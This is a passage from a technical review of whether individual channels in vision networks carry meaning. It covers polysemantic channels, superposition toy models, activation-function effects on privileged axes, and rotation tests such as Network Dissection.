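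Reversing a channel is the simplest change of direction, since it only flips the sign of one weight. For channel 492 of mixed4a, *Feature Visualization* places photographs from the whole range of activations between the most negative optimised image and the most positive one. The two ends seem to be opposites only early in the network. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) compared the photographs that most excite and most inhibit units in InceptionV1. In the first layer, the inhibiting images look like the exciting ones with their colours reversed, so that orange above black becomes black above orange. In late layers the pairing seems arbitrary, like the wheels and eyes that *Learned Features* reports for channel 484 of mixed4d. Hamblin and colleagues saw the same change for directions they had found by grouping similar activations,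 so it isn't limited to channels. In their experiment, people learned to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones in the first layer, but not in later layers.

Negative pictures also need careful interpretation because the network replaces negative values with zero. The next layer receives the same zero whether a channel was at −1 or −50, so a picture of what drives the channel to −50 shows a difference that the network discards. This also affects random directions, because about half of their weights are negative. If a researcher scores the activations before the replacement, as Lucid's tutorial does, channels far below zero can raise a random direction's score. Part of its picture may then reflect something that the rest of the network never receives, which puts random directions at a disadvantage against channels.

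### Channels that respond to unrelated things

Inspection by eye is much stronger evidence when a single clear case can settle the question. For example, one convincing exception refutes the idea that every channel stands for one concept.

The best-known exception is channel 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising several different images for this channel produced cats, foxes and cars. The paper concludes that neurons, by which it means channels, are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. Olah and colleagues later described the same channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A channel that responds strongly to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

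Olah and colleagues report that the optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle feature common to cats and cars. If the channel needed only a shared feature that people overlook, such as two round, shiny shapes side by side, optimisation would not have needed to add whiskers or legs. However, the method also rewards the images for being different from one another, which can introduce unrelated details. The photographs come from an independent search, so when they include the same subjects, the reward can't be the explanation. Olah and colleagues therefore consider the two kinds of picture together to be strong evidence. The photographs also show whether anything else activates the channel in practice.

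Other cases are less clear. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions a channel that reacts to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, such as guitars. The objects are unrelated, but lines divide the surfaces of both into regular sections. The channel may detect two things, or one pattern that we have no word for. In mixed4a, the photographs for one channel suggest baseballs, while its optimised images suggest stripes. For another channel, the photographs suggest clouds and the optimised images suggest fluffiness. A channel that looks polysemantic to someone who sorts photographs by object can therefore look consistent to someone who sorts them by texture.

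Polysemantic channels make a network much harder to follow. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They suspect superposition is the cause. Whatever the cause, such channels show that the network's axes don't always separate its concepts, but they don't show how many channels are polysemantic or whether any other set of axes would separate the concepts better.

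### Several pictures for one channel

A single optimised image would not have revealed that channel 55 responds to both cats and cars, because the loop climbs to one peak and such a channel has at least two. Ordinary units have a milder form of the same difficulty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied it mainly in the output units of a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The unit for "bell pepper" has to respond to several facets of its class, including red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut open, alone or in piles. When the loop starts from noise, nothing steers it towards one facet, so different parts of the image can develop towards different ones, producing a patchwork of colours and fragments.

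In other runs one facet takes over completely. Nguyen and colleagues averaged two photographs, a close-up of ostrich heads against the sky and a distant view of ostriches on a plain, and used blends of the two as starting images. The loop usually produced one scene or the other, and not a hybrid. Their remedy is to give every facet its own starting image:

1. Collect images that activate the unit. For an output unit these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a hidden unit they are the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most.
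2. Run each image through the network and record the activations of a whole layer, for example 4,096 numbers.
3. Compress these numbers to 50 and then to 2, so that every image becomes a point on a flat map where similar images lie close together.
4. Divide the map into clusters, ten in most of their examples.
5. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
6. Run the optimisation loop once from each average.

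The pictures for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a cashier and the front of the shop seen from the car park. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and the variety grew from the third layer upwards. The researchers hand-picked the examples of hidden units to show this variety, so the trend is only an impression.

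The method can also miss a facet. For one hidden unit, the loop was started once from a white photocopier and once from a truck, and both runs ended with something like a yellow dog. The lack of a picture of something is therefore weak evidence that a unit does not respond to it.

*Feature Visualization* uses a diversity term, which penalises similar images and needs no photographs. For channel 97 of mixed4a, optimising with this term produced four kinds of curve, while plain optimisation had produced a single picture.

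The main weakness of optimising images for diversity is that a researcher who asks for four images will get four different ones, even if the unit has only one facet. The differences also needn't be the ones a person would choose. For the channel that responds to balls, one might want football, golf and tennis balls in separate pictures, but the method may not separate them. *Feature Visualization* suggests that methods based on photographs split facets more naturally, though they may reveal less about how the network would behave on other kinds of image.

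Neither method changes the basis. The clusters depend only on distances between activation vectors. Rotating the activations preserves those distances and leaves the diversity term unchanged. The axes matter only because the researcher is still maximising one of the network's own units. The extra pictures make that unit easier to describe, but we can't tell from them whether it was the right thing to describe.

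The pictures also don't settle whether a unit has one meaning or several. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the picture for one hidden unit combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks. The researchers suggested calling it a "something underwater" unit. But the clusters of photographs may have been too coarse to separate the animals, or the unit may really combine several concepts. The researchers tried two other techniques for tracing the unit's activation back to the image, but the results were inconclusive.

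### Splitting a channel by its causes

More recent methods sort images by how they activate a unit instead of by how they look. Suppose a channel adds up two channels from the layer below, one for fur and one for parallel lines. A photograph of a dog activates the fur channel at 9 and the line channel at 0, and a drawing of a maze does the reverse. The upper channel's activation is 9 for both images, so it can't distinguish them, but the contributions from the lower channels can.

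Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, apply this idea to ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. They call their units neurons, but score each image by the unit's highest activation at any position, which is the spatial maximum of a channel. For each unit k they take the 100 images that activate it most and compute the contribution of every lower unit i,

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

which is the lower unit's activation multiplied by its effect on the upper one. They then sort the 100 lists of contributions into clusters, usually two, and treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. In this way they separated hairy dogs from mazes in one unit and lipstick from boars in another.

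Contributions have an advantage over the layer's full activation vector, which also reflects everything else in the photograph. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon. Its photographs seemed far apart when compared by their full activations, because some contained aeroplanes and others boats. The contributions were mostly unaffected by these differences.

Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered and compared the crops using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Images within a virtual neuron were more similar to each other than images in groups formed from the full activations. This comparison is fair because both methods made the same number of groups. Comparing virtual neurons with the unsplit unit is less informative, because splitting almost any collection in two makes the halves more uniform. The number of virtual neurons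 was also fixed in advance, so even a unit that detects only lines was split into two. No people rated the groups, and the researchers leave human feedback to later work.

Others have tried to avoid having the researcher choose the number of groups. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score a unit on how cleanly its top activations cluster, how well the clusters match labelled categories and how distinct the clusters are according to CLIP. They calibrate each part against chance and multiply the three, so a unit needs to do well on all of them to score highly. *SPICE*, presented by Lee, Kwon and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, chooses the number of clusters for each unit automatically. It also avoids rules that work for only one type of network, which let Lee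 and colleagues compare polysemantic units in convolutional networks and transformers.

A virtual neuron is a label for a group of images. The network computes a single number for the whole unit, so a researcher can't optimise an image for just one of the unit's meanings. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the unit's incoming weights among subunits. Like PURE, it clusters the contributions from the layer below, but its algorithm also finds the number of clusters. If a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, for example, a lower unit that contributes mostly on ocean images has its whole weight assigned to the ocean subunit. If the lower unit contributes about equally to all three, each subunit gets a third of the weight. The divided weights always add up to the original weight, so the subunits add up to the original unit and the network's output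 doesn't change.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They split one unit into two subunits and another into four, and labelled the resulting groups of images by hand. Across the layer, a score for how similar a unit's top images are rose from 36.2 to 64.9. That score is based on the model's own internal representation, not on human judgement, and a second measure used three AI models as judges.

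The subunits also make the distinction between a channel and a direction less clear. Before the nonlinear function is applied, a subunit's value is the dot product of its weights with the activation vector of the layer below, plus a constant. Each subunit is therefore a direction in that lower layer, as the original unit was.

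## Theory and toy networks: when single neurons should carry meaning

We can't tell from pictures alone whether a network's channels are better units of analysis than other directions, because the images that most strongly activate a random direction can also look coherent. We can instead ask whether the way a network computes or learns would make concepts line up with its channels. Part of the answer comes from mathematics and the rest from toy networks, which are so small that researchers can specify every feature in the data and check where the network stores it.

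A feature here means a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear. Toy networks have no image positions, so each channel contains only one neuron and is usually called a neuron.

### Layers whose axes mean nothing

Suppose a layer computes the activation vector h = W₁x from its input x, where W₁ is a table of weights, and the next layer computes W₂h. Both steps are linear, meaning that they only multiply numbers by weights and add up the results. Let U be a rotation, so that UᵀU = I. Then

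W₂W₁x = W₂(UᵀU)W₁x = (W₂Uᵀ)(UW₁)x.

A network with the weights UW₁ and W₂Uᵀ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, although its activation vectors are Uh instead of h. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this identity to describe the freedom between adjacent layers of a linear network. Visualising every neuron in both networks would give two different sets of pictures for the same computation, and neither set would be more correct.

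Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same argument about word vectors and about the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each transformer block reads and adds to. They say these representations have no privileged basis. Directions in them can still have meanings, but a researcher has to find those directions some other way, for instance by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man".

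This argument may also help explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got few readable pictures from queries and keys in vision transformers. Each attention head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, which stay the same when both rotate together, so their individual entries correspond to arbitrary axes. Ghiasi and colleagues suggested that the cause was the small number of entries in each query and key, which could also matter.

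### How a nonlinearity makes the axes special

Most layers also contain a nonlinear step. The usual one replaces negative numbers with zero, separately for each neuron, and is called ReLU. Take the activation vector h = (1, −1) and a rotation by 45 degrees:

- Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves this unchanged.
- Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating this gives (0.71, 0.71).

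The results differ, and adjusting the next layer's weights can't generally make up for the difference. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), so the next layer of the original network receives the same input for both. If we rotate them before applying ReLU, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0), which remain distinct. The rotated network therefore discards different information from the original.

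*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which changes of axes are compatible with different nonlinear functions. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that ReLU allows only reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Neither affects feature visualisation much. Reordering changes a neuron's label, and rescaling multiplies its objective by a positive constant, so the same image still scores highest.

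A layer with such a nonlinearity has a privileged basis, which favours features that line up with neurons. If a feature has its own neuron, the network can set a threshold for that feature without affecting any other, whereas a feature spread over several neurons has to share their thresholds. Elhage and colleagues say that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense if the layer has a privileged basis, but they stress that features often don't align with neurons even then.

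### Why a network would store more features than it has neurons

One reason features can be misaligned with neurons is that a layer may hold more features than it has neurons. It can do this through superposition, which stores features along directions that are not at right angles to one another. The number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

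Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network that compresses a list of n features into m hidden neurons, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list. The feature values are invented. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x is the list of features, x′ is the reconstruction and b is a list of constants called biases. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

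Without the ReLU at the end, the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, sparsity matters a lot. The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden neuron, shows why. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network could store only feature 1 and always output the average value of feature 2, for an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store both with opposite signs, as h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active at once, in which case each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected squared error is then p²/3 overall.

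| Probability that a feature is active | Error if feature 2 is ignored | Error if both share the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Of these two options, sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. They found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and giving it sole use of the neuron.

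Real visual features are probably sparse, since any one feature, such as a dog's head, is absent from most places in most photographs. But the toy data also had features that were independent of each other. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, the network tended to store them at right angles. It tended to store features that never occurred together in opposite directions. If this carries over to larger networks, the features that interfere with each other should be ones that rarely appear in the same image, such as cats and car fronts.

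### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained the network to store five features of varying importance in two hidden neurons. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

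Suppose the five directions have length 1 and point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The table shows how strongly each feature, when fully active on its own, activates the two neurons and the direction at 72 degrees.

| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction at 72° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
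| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 |

Imagine that feature 2 is a cat's face and feature 3 is the front of a car. Each objective would then give a different picture:

- **Neuron 2** gives a cat's face mixed with parts of a car, because the optimisation loop pushes the two features with weights of 0.95 and 0.59.
- **The direction at 72 degrees** gives mainly a cat's face. The car and feature 1 each get a push of only 0.31.
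- **The layer objective** gives whichever feature the starting image resembles most, because each of the five produces an activation vector of length 1.

The photographs that most activate neuron 2 could be misleading. If photographs rarely show a cat and a car together, the top ones will all be clear pictures of cats, and the neuron will look like a cat detector. Pictures of cars will rank lower, because a fully active car feature activates the neuron only as much as a cat feature at 62 per cent strength.

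The network also uses the 72-degree direction to recover feature 2, since its reconstruction takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction. The final ReLU removes the two values of −0.81, and a slightly negative bias reduces the two values of 0.31. Feature visualisation includes neither step. If the loop adds features 1 and 3 at full strength, the score on the 72-degree direction rises from 1.00 to 1.62, and the activation vector still points at exactly 72 degrees. Cosine weighting therefore wouldn't prevent the mixture, so even the right direction can give an impure optimised image when features are packed this tightly.

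Neuron 2 looks polysemantic here partly because of the pentagon's orientation. The hidden layer is linear, so we can rotate it without changing any output. A rotation of 18 degrees would put feature 2 exactly on neuron 2's axis. But no rotation can line up five features with two neurons, so superposition remains whichever axes we choose.

### Neurons that share features

To see what happens when the neurons do have a special role, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest error.

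| Probability that a feature is active | How the best network stored the features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Each stored feature had its own neuron |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three features had their own neurons, and three more shared two neurons |
| 0.15 | Two features had their own neurons, and five shared three neurons |
| 0.12 | One feature had its own neuron, and six shared four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | Eight features shared all five neurons |
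| 0.04 or less | Each feature activated a pair of neurons |

A layer can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. A researcher who finds a channel that responds only to curves can't assume that the other channels in that layer each respond to only one feature.

The last row shows how a direction can separate features that single neurons mix. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if each of ten features has its own pair, every neuron responds to four features. If each feature raises both its neurons to 1, a picture for one neuron would mix its four features equally. The direction that gives equal weight to one feature's two neurons scores 1.41 for that feature, 0.71 for any feature that shares one of the neurons and 0 for the rest, so a picture for this direction would favour that feature.

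Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this toy network. The ReLU in its hidden layer doesn't help with the task, and if that layer has a bias, the network uses it to shift activations above zero, where ReLU has no effect. They therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute values of the features, which requires a nonlinearity. With three features and six neurons, each feature got one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. Features can therefore line up with individual neurons when the task requires the nonlinearity and the network has enough neurons.

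Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, reached similar conclusions by calculating what fraction of a dimension each feature should get in a toy model. The most important features get a dimension to themselves, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. Sparser inputs lead to more sharing, but the amount also depends on the architecture. This suggests channels will give the clearest pictures of the features that matter most to the network's task, although neither study tested this on images.

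A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to represent every feature separately. Random initial weights may happen to push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there. The cause of polysemanticity affects which unit to visualise. If the layer has enough dimensions and its features lie at right angles, some rotation would give each feature its own axis. Under superposition no rotation can do this, so researchers need a larger set of directions, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders.

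### Changing the activation function

A network's activation function, such as ReLU, is the function it applies to its activations. If this function is what makes the neurons' axes special, changing it should change which directions are special. George Bird, of the University of Manchester, has tested this in experiments, mostly on autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild it.

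Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Networks normally apply it to each neuron separately. Bird applied it along a different set of axes, b₁, b₂ and so on:

f(h) = Σ tanh(h · bᵢ) bᵢ.

The networks learned to reconstruct handwritten digits or small colour photographs from the CIFAR dataset. To see where the activation vectors clustered, Bird rotated an arrow through a full circle in the plane containing two of the chosen axes. At each angle, he measured the share of activation vectors within about 26 degrees of the arrow.

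In the main example, a network with 24 hidden neurons, very few vectors fell near the arrow before training. After training, the share near it rose and fell regularly, with peaks at the tanh axes. The swing covered around 90 per cent of the test images in some planes and was close to zero in many others. Bird repeated the measurement on a network with ten hidden neurons, using random axes, the neurons' own axes and the tanh axes. Only the tanh axes gave a clear, regular signal.

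In the small networks, Bird measured a layer with no activation function before it. Tanh was applied only afterwards, so it couldn't have squeezed the vectors into place directly, and training must have moved them there. This is strong evidence that an activation function can make particular axes special, and that the neurons' own axes matter only because networks normally apply the function along them. Feature visualisation applied to one of these hidden neurons would maximise an arbitrary direction.

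The pattern had exceptions. When there was one more tanh direction than there were dimensions, activation vectors clustered away from those directions in the small networks but along them in larger ones. Some networks showed a signal only with a much wider cone.

Clustering along an axis also doesn't show that the axis has a clear meaning. Bird looked for meanings by comparing the CIFAR classes on a few hand-picked axes. One axis separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, which he interpreted as sky and water against woodland. He suggested that another might detect vehicles, metal or the colour grey. These are one person's interpretations, and some of the other axes he examined didn't separate the classes.

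Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, went on to remove the special axes altogether. He compared ordinary tanh with a version that shortens the whole activation vector and leaves its direction unchanged:

f(h) = tanh(‖h‖) · h/‖h‖.

Ordinary tanh and the new version give the same result along any single neuron's axis, but the new version treats all directions alike, so Bird calls it isotropic. For h = (1, −1), rotating by 45 degrees and then applying isotropic tanh gives (0.89, 0), and so does applying it before rotating. With ordinary tanh, rotating first gives (0.89, 0), while applying tanh first gives (1.08, 0).

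Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR, keeping everything else the same. The layer under study had 18 neurons. He counted the activation vectors within about 41 degrees of the plane between each pair of neuron axes, then summed the counts. With ordinary tanh, the total rose from about 2,000 early in training to typically about 200,000 at the end. With isotropic tanh, it stayed at around 2,000. These totals can count the same image in several planes, but the difference is still large.

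The vectors gathered into narrow beams along the axes or diagonally between them with ordinary tanh, but mostly spread out smoothly with isotropic tanh. Deeper isotropic networks also formed some clusters, but mostly not along the neurons' axes, so the data can produce clusters even when the activation function doesn't. The results were similar with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them.

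The diagonal beams limit what we can conclude about feature visualisation. A vector halfway between two neurons' axes activates both equally, so visualising either neuron would show only part of what the cluster represents.

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, showed directly that neurons in an isotropic network are interchangeable with other directions. He trained classifiers on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, then rotated the axes of their hidden layers. Across 20 repeats, the output changed by about 0.0008 per cent on average, probably because of rounding errors. The same network can therefore have many sets of neuron pictures, just as in the linear case. All of these experiments used small networks without convolutional layers, so they establish a cause but don't show how strong it is in a network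 like InceptionV1, which takes rotation tests on trained networks to measure.

### Why the same neurons might recur in different networks

Channels such as curve detectors turn up in many vision networks, which we wouldn't expect if channels were arbitrary axes. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. The paper is mainly about comparing artificial networks with brains, but its theorems apply to any two networks that meet their assumptions.

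The paper distinguishes two ways in which networks can match. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activation vectors into the other's, so a single neuron may correspond to a mixture of neurons in the other network. In strong alignment, individual neurons match one to one, apart from their order and scale. The paper's main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned in two adjacent layers, every neuron in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity affects the task must have a matching neuron in the other network.

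The proof for ReLU depends on the point where a neuron switches on. As the input changes and the neuron's value before the ReLU passes zero, the slope of its output changes suddenly. A linear map that loses no information can stretch and mix activations, but it can't remove this kink or move it to other inputs. If the networks match before and after the ReLU, the second network must have a kink at the same inputs, and only a neuron that switches at the same point can produce it.

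The theorem also sets a minimum share of neurons that must match. If a layer has d neurons and any network of this design needs at least m of them to solve the task, at least m/d of the neurons have a counterpart. In a layer of 100 neurons where the task needs at least 80, that is at least 80 per cent. A harder task needs more neurons, which leaves fewer ways to arrange them. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, under similar conditions, a weak match at the final layer implies matches in all earlier layers.

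These proofs cover networks with few or no spare neurons. Spare neurons weaken the guarantee, and nobody has shown that large image classifiers have so few. Exact weak alignment is also unrealistic, although Yamins and Nayebi have versions of the theorems for approximate matches.

Even where the theory holds, it explains why neurons recur across networks but not why each would have a single meaning. Two networks could both contain a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A hard task and a lack of spare neurons might also lead us to expect superposition. So finding a channel's picture in several networks is evidence that the channel is not an arbitrary axis, but the picture may still show a mixture of features.

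### Whether a direction keeps its meaning at every strength

Interpreting neurons and interpreting directions both assume that the direction of an activation vector determines which feature is present and its length determines how strongly. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that this assumption can fail because of the nonlinearities in later layers.

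Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(h · w − 1), and an image gives h · w = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. If we triple the length of h, h · w becomes 1.5 and the neuron outputs 0.5. The later layer now represents something different, although the direction in the earlier layer is the same. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1's classification changed to cheetah.

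"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes dividing activation space into regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, each later neuron stays either on or off, so the rest of the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. Crossing a boundary switches a neuron on or off. On this view, a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes that the network treats similarly, and one direction can pass through several such groups.

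The evidence for this view is mixed. In InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between those of the same class. The difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. Black and colleagues also expected to find dense boundaries wherever scaling a vector changed the predicted class. They found many boundaries when they shrank the vectors, but few when they enlarged them, even though the predicted class still changed.

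Some of Black and colleagues' results also support the idea that directions carry meaning. Using a standard method for breaking activations into a few recurring components, they found directions that seemed to have largely consistent meanings in both InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. The cougar's new label was also a related one, another big cat. They conclude that some directions do have clear meanings and that the idea needs modifying rather than replacing.

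Black and colleagues conceded more in replies to comments on the forum version of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*. If every boundary passes through the origin, lengthening a vector never takes it across one, so polytopes amount to directions. In the example above, this would mean removing the −1. Another commenter pointed out that transformers rescale activation vectors to roughly a standard length before each block processes them, which should favour representations that depend only on direction. Black and colleagues agreed that this seemed reasonable.

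The objection applies to channels as much as to other directions. It matters more for optimised images than for photographs, because optimisation can push a unit's activation far beyond its normal range, as it did in Stable Diffusion. An optimised image may correctly show what raises a direction's score, but later layers may respond differently to such an extreme activation than to an ordinary one.

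## Rotation tests: comparing neurons with random directions

Theory gives features a reason to line up with a network's channels, but it can't tell us how closely they do so in a large network trained on photographs. Researchers measure this by rotating a layer's activations and checking whether the new axes are less meaningful than the old ones. Most of these tests follow the same basic steps:

1. Record the layer's activation vectors for a collection of inputs.
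2. Score how well single axes match something outside the layer, such as concepts that people have labelled or the neurons of another network.
3. Draw a random rotation Q, replace every activation vector h with Qh, and score the new axes in the same way.

Each new axis is a random direction, like those Szegedy and colleagues compared with single units by eye. Together, the new axes carry all the information the old ones did. If the score stays the same, the channels are no better than random directions. If it falls, the network's own axes are special in whatever respect the score measures.

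Some researchers also use partial rotations. A rotation in many dimensions turns separate planes, each by its own angle. The partial rotation Qᵅ turns each plane by a fraction α of its angle, so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 is the full rotation. Researchers can then see whether the score keeps falling as the axes move further from the network's own.

### Counting concept detectors

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, ran a rotation test on AlexNet. They wanted a score that a computer could calculate for every channel (they say "unit") without asking anyone to judge pictures. For this they assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. They score a channel as follows:

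1. Find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images.
2. Enlarge the channel's activations to the size of each image, and mark the region M where they exceed this level.
3. Compare M with the region L that carries the label for a concept, adding up the areas over the whole collection: IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|.
4. Repeat step 3 for every concept and keep the best match.

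IoU (intersection over union) is the area that the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Zhou and colleagues call a channel a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. This is a lenient standard, since two regions of equal size need to share only about 8 per cent of their area to reach it. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

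To check the labels, the researchers asked people online whether each one described the image patches that most activated the channel. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, 71 per cent of votes supported the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The automatic labels are therefore most trustworthy in conv5, the layer used for the rotation test.

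That test used the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise types of scene. After a full random rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, the number fell further as α increased. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both.

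The rotation barely reduced the network's accuracy. In one version of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers from scratch, either on the original activations or on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it. We would expect this, since the next layer's weights can compensate for the rotation. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate even when one has five times as many concept detectors as the other.

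The number of detectors also depended on how the researchers built and trained the network. When they tripled the width of conv5 to 768 channels in a version of AlexNet without the usual final layers, many more concepts had a detector, although accuracy hardly changed. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more. This fits the toy networks, where features got their own neurons if there were enough neurons. However, a wider layer is also more likely to contain a channel that matches a concept by chance.

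Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each channel's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but they didn't test this. So we can't assume that every network's channels stand out from random directions as much as AlexNet's do.

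### What the 80 per cent figure measures

A channel that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary gets a low score, even if its meaning is clear. This could explain the drop only if random directions matched such missing concepts more often than channels do. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

Counting makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. If a rotation lowered a channel's IoU from 0.05 to 0.03, the channel would no longer be counted, although its match was already poor. And if ten rotated channels all matched "sky", they would add only one concept to the count. An 80 per cent fall in the count therefore doesn't show that the axes became 80 per cent less interpretable. Zhou and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which suggests that the existence of a drop is more reliable than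 its size.

The test also compares the channels only with random axes. A carefully chosen rotation might produce more detectors than the original channels, but Network Dissection didn't look for one.

### Why random directions can still look fine

*Probing the Probes* presents the results of Szegedy and colleagues and of Network Dissection as conflicting evidence on whether neurons are special. But the two studies looked at different parts of the activation ranking. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images that most activated a direction. Network Dissection used the top 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations across all images and positions. The conv5 layer has 13 × 13 positions, so this averages almost one position per image. Network Dissection also lowers a channel's score for every labelled region the channel misses.

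Zhou and colleagues picked five concepts and compared the best channel for each with the best axis after a random rotation. For most of the concepts, the channel had both the higher IoU and the more convincing top images. But for some, such as heads, the top images for the rotated axis looked highly consistent, and its poorer match over the whole collection showed only in the IoU.

For example, suppose that labelled heads cover 10,000 positions, and that a channel and a random direction each exceed their thresholds at 10,000 positions.

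| | Positions that fall on heads | Calculation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 4,000 | 4,000 / 16,000 | 0.25 |
| Random direction | 700 | 700 / 19,300 | 0.036 |

The random direction doesn't count as a head detector, because 93 per cent of its strong responses are to other things. But if its strongest responses are among the 700 positions on heads, its top nine images will all show heads, and a viewer will see no difference between it and the channel.

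*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar result for BERT, a language model. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave annotators sets of sentences that strongly activated either a coordinate or a random direction in BERT's final layer. The annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for coordinates and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but they didn't distinguish coordinates from random directions. One coordinate had three incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of text the sentences came from. However, there is less reason to expect special axes in BERT's final layer than in conv5, so its coordinates may be little better than random directions.

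### Matching neurons across networks

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled. Another way to test the axes is to check whether a separately trained network has the same ones. Khosla and Williams (2023) describe two hypotheses in *Soft Matching Distance*. The convergent basis hypothesis is that networks that start from different random weights end up with similar neurons. The arbitrary basis hypothesis is that they learn the same geometry, but one network's axes are randomly rotated relative to the other's.

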